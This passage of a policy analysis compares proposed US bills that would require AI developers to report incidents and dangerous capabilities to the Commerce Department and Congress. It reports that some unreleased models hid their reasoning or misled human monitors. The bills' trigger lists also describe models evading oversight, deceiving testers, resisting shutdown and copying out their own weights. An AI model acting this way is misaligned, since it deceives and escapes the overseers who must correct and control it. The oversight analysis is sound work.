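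Coxon's warning reached a legislature, though not one that oversees AI developers. It was a judgement about the whole industry. In The Korea Times' account of his testimony, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), he cited the already public attack on Hugging Face and revealed no unpublished test results.

A disclosure in November was closer to a dangerous-capability finding. More than two dozen sources told Axios about problems with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Casar said the public deserved to hear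 from the employees directly. A committee can use an anonymous press account to decide what to ask about, but does not get a witness or a document from it.

No employee of an AI company appears to have publicly given a federal regulator or congressional committee a specific finding that the company had withheld. Some may have done so in confidence. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should at least show whether employees are reporting to that office.

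## Two federal bills: the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would create a federal reporting duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require AI developers to report a dangerous capability within seven days, even if nothing has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require them to report an incident within 72 hours, but a dangerous test result alone would not count as an incident. Both bills would send the reports to the Commerce Department, and neither provides a remedy if the department fails to tell Congress. Congress had passed neither bill by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

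### What Moran's bill would make companies report

Moran's bill covers only models that the Commerce Secretary has designated as able to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require their developers to report:

- a model's apparent attempts to evade human oversight, deceive its testers or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
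- theft of a model's weights, credible attempts at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, "when unprompted", materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to think the implications are serious
- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise manage
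- near misses

Commerce could add other dangers by regulation. No trigger requires a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a company would have to report findings well below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The seven days start when the company "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred, so it would have to report even if it was not certain. In August 2026, OpenAI could have doubted that Astra was "Critical" and still reasonably believed that the model could help attackers.

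Almost any new frontier model is likely to speed up some kind of cyberattack, so with such a wide trigger, Commerce might receive a report about every release and struggle to pick out the alarming ones.

The trigger for AI research may be too narrow because it excludes prompted work, and engineers normally prompt models to write code or run experiments. Read literally, the clause would let a model automate most of a laboratory's research without the company having to report anything under that heading.

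Testers sometimes stage a situation to see whether a model will deceive them or resist shutdown. The bill exempts such behaviour if it arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. The company would be the first to judge whether the last condition is met. The exemption applies only to the first item on the list. If a test showed that a model could attack infrastructure, the company would have to report the result even though its testers had asked for the attack.

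The near-miss clause covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's actions, a user's lack of skill, or luck. For example, a developer would have to report an attack that only the target's firewall stopped. If the developer's own monitoring stopped the attack, the clause would not apply, though the model's behaviour might still be reportable. Companies would therefore not have to report every routine success of their safeguards, but Commerce would learn less about how often those safeguards were needed.

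### Who in Congress would hear, and when

If a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce must inform ten members of Congress within 48 hours of receiving it. They are the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, the minority leader in each chamber, and the chairs of six committees: House Science, House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce, Senate Energy, and the two intelligence committees.

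The bill leaves out the ranking members (the senior minority members) of all six committees, so a party that controlled both chambers would have eight of the ten recipients. The Gang of Eight, who receive limited notice of covert action, are evenly split between the parties because they include the ranking members of the intelligence committees. Moran's party will be in the minority from January, so under his bill only two Republicans would be sure to hear of an emergency. Adding the six ranking members would let the minority's specialists question the department without relying on a chair to tell them.

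Commerce would have 30 days to tell Congress about less urgent reports, but the wording of this deadline seems to contain a mistake. It applies to reports under "paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill means supplemental reports, the updates that companies send as they learn more. Read literally, the bill would never require Commerce to tell Congress about a company's first report unless it involved an imminent or ongoing risk. Moran probably meant the 30 days to cover all reports, and Congress could fix this with a small amendment.

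*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Moran's office, also describes the 48-hour notice requirement more broadly than the bill's text does. For example, it lists evidence that a model can improve itself as a trigger. Under the text, such evidence would have to present an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and Commerce would decide whether it did.

Even if Congress corrected the 30-day clause, the leaders could still learn of a risk too late. Suppose OpenAI had reported its Astra finding on 14 August, a week after announcing it, and Commerce had considered the risk serious but not imminent. Commerce could have waited until 13 September to inform the leaders, ten days after OpenAI released the model.

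### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have further duties, and those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have the most duties.

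A critical safety incident can be unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or deception by a model that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would make stolen weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The 72 hours would start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for each day of a violation.

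The larger developers must also send the Under Secretary, at least every three months, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They can propose a different schedule, but unlike in California, the Under Secretary has to agree to it. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a wider duty to report catastrophic risk from the company's models in general. The bill's text requires the summary of risks from internal use, but for the wider information it only gives companies a confidential channel.

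The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to judge whether a company manages its risks adequately. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report first. If new information or an unexpected capability overturned its earlier conclusions, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. If it determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

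A verifier could catch a finding that the company had not reported. But the company chooses and pays the verifier, and the bill gives the verifier access "upon request", so the verifier may need to know that a test took place before it can ask for the result. The verifier also weighs benefits against risks rather than judging capability alone, so a verifier that trusted the company's safeguards would have no reason to file an urgent report, however capable the model.

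### Emergency orders and what reaches Congress

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and would normally follow a warning and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. A company that disobeys could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

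Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive full information about these orders but little about what companies had reported.

| Document | What Commerce has | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The full report, within 72 hours | Anonymised, combined data once a year, starting by 1 January 2028 |
| Summary of risk from internal use | The summary, normally every three months | Nothing specified |
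| Verifier's assessment | The full assessment, at least every six months | Nothing specified, but the company must publish a redacted version |
| Emergency order | The order, its reasons and any technical assessment | All of these within three days; a report on the use of the power at least every six months |

The orders would go to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, with a classified annex if necessary. The committees would also receive notice within seven days if an order ended or a court changed it.

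These rules would have helped Congress in June 2026, when the department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models without disclosing its reasons. Under the bill, the executive branch could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. An administration could still avoid the duty to notify by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to American technology.

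State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and risk summaries, and could sue companies that broke the reporting rules. The California attorney general could therefore read an individual report, while the chair of the House committee that oversees the Commerce Department would see it only as part of an annual total. If the department can safely share these reports with dozens of state officials, it could also share them with a few committee chairs and ranking members.

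### A finding on day 0, reported on day 37

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion tests an unreleased model on day 0 and finds a dangerous cyber capability. Nobody has misused the model or lost control of it. The company reports the result to Commerce on day 37. Assume both bills are in force and Commerce has designated the model under Moran's bill.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | EU rules |
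|---|---|---|---|
| Report due | Day 7 | No incident deadline; perhaps in the next risk summary | By the model's release, under the Code of Practice |
| Late on day 37? | By 30 days | Not necessarily | No, if the model is still unreleased |
| Maximum penalty | $60 million, or 0.3% of turnover | None for a missing incident report | $600 million, or 3% of turnover, if the company broke the AI Act |

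Moran's bill sets a maximum penalty of $2 million and counts each late day as a separate offence, so 30 late days could cost a company $60 million. The maximum penalty would reach the EU ceiling of $600 million after 300 late days. In this example, the company would clearly have missed the deadline in Moran's bill, but it might not have breached EU rules.

The actual penalty would probably be smaller. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing if the company requested one, and consider the company's good faith, its record and the gravity of the delay. EPA collected less than 6% of its theoretical maximum from DuPont, and at that rate the company would pay under $3.6 million. For a company of this size, that may be a small price for avoiding a month of official scrutiny before a release. The company might worry more about the Secretary's power to inspect records and order corrective action.

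Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours may never start, because a successful test is not on the list of incidents. The model did what its testers asked, so there was no loss of control or deception, nobody was harmed, and nobody stole the weights. If a criminal later used the model for a disastrous attack, the 72 hours would start then. A capability can appear in the quarterly summary, but the company might leave it out if the danger came from what customers could do with the model rather than from the company's own use of it. If the capability belonged in a summary due on day 20, the company could face up to $17 million for the delay until day 37.

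Neither bill would serve Congress well. Under Moran's bill, with the 30-day clause corrected, congressional leaders might not hear until day 67, and under the FRONTIER Act they would hear only if the Secretary issued an emergency order. Adding dangerous-capability findings to the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents would solve the first half of the problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework takes that approach by including dangerous cyber capabilities among the events developers must promptly report.

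### Immunity in exchange for candour

Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a company's report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential but would give developers no comparable immunity.

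Moran's bill makes three exceptions:

- Agencies can use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- Commerce can use it to check whether the company complied with the reporting duty and to punish a breach.
- Anyone can still hold the company liable for the underlying event if they prove the case with information obtained independently.

The argument for immunity is that the government needs to learn about dangers more than it needs evidence for a trial. Without protection, a company's lawyers might remove details of what failed and who knew, or advise the company to conclude that it did not "reasonably believe" anything reportable had happened. A seven-day deadline strengthens the argument, because early reports will contain mistakes that could look like admissions. Kolt and colleagues recommended liability protection for this reason,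 and Australia's review of the Medicare breach proposed something similar.

The argument against this protection is that a company could act negligently, report the result and so keep its own account from being used in court. If the report admitted that managers ignored three warnings, a hospital that lost its records in the attack could not use that admission as evidence. The hospital could still seek the original emails and logs, since the company did not create them solely for the report. But it would first have to learn that they existed, and the bill would not require anyone to tell the victims.

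Prosecutors would also have difficulty showing that they had obtained their evidence independently of the report. If a report led an investigator to a particular engineer, the company could argue that everything the engineer said came from the report. Two of the Iran-Contra convictions were overturned for a similar reason. The restriction on governments may also be broader than the one on courts, because it covers any "information submitted". A company could attach thousands of existing records to its report and then dispute where the government got each one.

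Protecting the report itself seems worth the drawbacks, as long as the original records stay available. The ban on using the information to regulate is harder to defend. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network praised the bill for giving the government a view of dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate". But an agency that learned from a report that a company's safeguards had failed would have good reason to require better ones. The exception for preventing risks might allow that, or a court might decide that the ban took priority. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the word "regulate".

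Another House bill, introduced on 18 November by Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres, would create a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would assign no civil or criminal liability and have no enforcement powers. Other authorities could still pursue the company involved. The board would choose which incidents to investigate by majority vote, so it would not replace a duty to report every dangerous finding.

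### If the Commerce Secretary does not tell Congress

Both bills make it an offence for a company to fail to report, but neither sets any consequence if the Secretary fails to report to Congress. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary assesses the fines and decides which cases to refer to the attorney general, and is unlikely to do either over the department's own failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect when the company receives it, even if Congress has not received it. The laws on intelligence have the same gap.

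Congress would probably find out about an emergency order it had not been told of, because the affected company would know of it and the Secretary must publish final orders. A missing notice under Moran's bill would be much harder to detect, because Commerce would not have to publish even the number of reports it received. The reporting company could tell Congress itself, since nothing in the bill forbids that, but it might not want to.

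One remedy is for companies to file with the committees and the department at the same time. Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill would let employees take a warning to any member of Congress. If companies had a similar route, an administration could not easily claim executive privilege over a document that a company had sent to Congress. This again risks leaks, but limiting the notice to the company's name, the date and the type of danger would reduce that risk. The committees could then ask Commerce for the rest.

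An inspector general could compare the reports Commerce received with the notices it sent. Congress could also let the inspector general decide which reports required notice, as it now does for urgent concerns in intelligence. But a president can dismiss an inspector general. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be more independent. The FRONTIER Act already requires the office to report to two committees every year on the market for verifiers, and Congress could add a check of the department's notices to that report.

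Congress could also make funding conditional on being notified, as it did for CIA covert operations under the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974. Cutting the budget of the office that reads the reports would be self-defeating, because dangerous findings would go unread. Withholding part of the budget for the Secretary's own office would put pressure on the person responsible. Charles Cooper's constitutional objection to such conditions would carry less weight here than in a dispute over secret diplomacy. But Congress can withhold money only if it knows that a required notice is missing, so a funding condition would work best alongside an independent check.

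The FRONTIER Act would let a company sue if the executive branch restricts its model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk without following the act. Congress, by contrast, would have to rely on letters, hearings and subpoenas.

### Waiting for definitions

Under Moran's bill, no company would have to report until the Commerce Department decides which models and developers the law covers. The department would have 180 days to consult companies and experts and issue regulations. The bill sets no default threshold if the department misses that deadline.

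The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 suggests that it might. Once the government issues a final rule, that law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the rule in April 2024. CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline for finishing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

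CISA then missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still there on 11 November. Companies had complained about the cost, the number of organisations covered and the overlap with other federal rules, and asked for clearer definitions. The law's 72-hour deadline still did not apply to anyone more than four years after Congress passed the law.

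An AI rule should be easier to write than a cyber incident rule, because it would cover perhaps a dozen companies instead of operators across many industries. But those companies have good lawyers, and which capabilities make a model dangerous is at least as open to dispute as what counts as a serious cyber incident. A Secretary who disliked the law could also delay it by not finishing the regulations.

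The FRONTIER Act depends less on later decisions because it defines covered developers and incidents itself. The Under Secretary would mainly have to set up a system for receiving reports before the 72-hour duty could work. The requirement for companies to hire a verifier is more vulnerable to delay, because it would not take effect until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first organisation with room to take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that.

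Biden's 2023 order avoided the problem by applying a threshold of 10^26 operations until Commerce set its own. Moran's bill could do the same. A computing threshold is crude, but companies would have a duty from the start.

### The bills after the midterm elections

Moran also introduced a narrower bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to be able to shut their systems down. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, and covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would therefore not have required OpenAI to report its finding on Astra, and might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test with an unreleased model.

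The American AI Security Act, proposed by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the government look for dangerous capabilities itself. Developers would give the NSA access to a model and its safety tests before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would take 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that a company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The bill would bring a finding like the one on Astra to an agency before the public could use the model, but not necessarily soon after the company made the finding.

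| Bill | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 | Moran (Republican) | Introduced 25 June; referred to House Energy and Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced 23 July; referred to House Energy and Commerce and House Science; Trahan is revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Introduced 23 July; in House Homeland Security |
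| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Introduced 10 November; referred to House Energy and Commerce and House Intelligence |
| ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create the investigations board | Luttrell (Republican), Torres (Democrat) | Introduced 18 November |

Moran's bill had no co-sponsors in July (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, and Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

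After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill without waiting for Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She published a summary on 19 November but not the full text, so it is unclear whether her version would make dangerous test results reportable.

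The original bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, displacing the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants to override only state laws weaker than the bill. The change may lose Republican and industry support, because a single national standard was much of what the bill offered companies. Without the change, though, the bill could end some of the reports that states now receive while leaving bare capability findings outside its own 72-hour rule.

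In the new Congress, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and at least 259 House seats. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.
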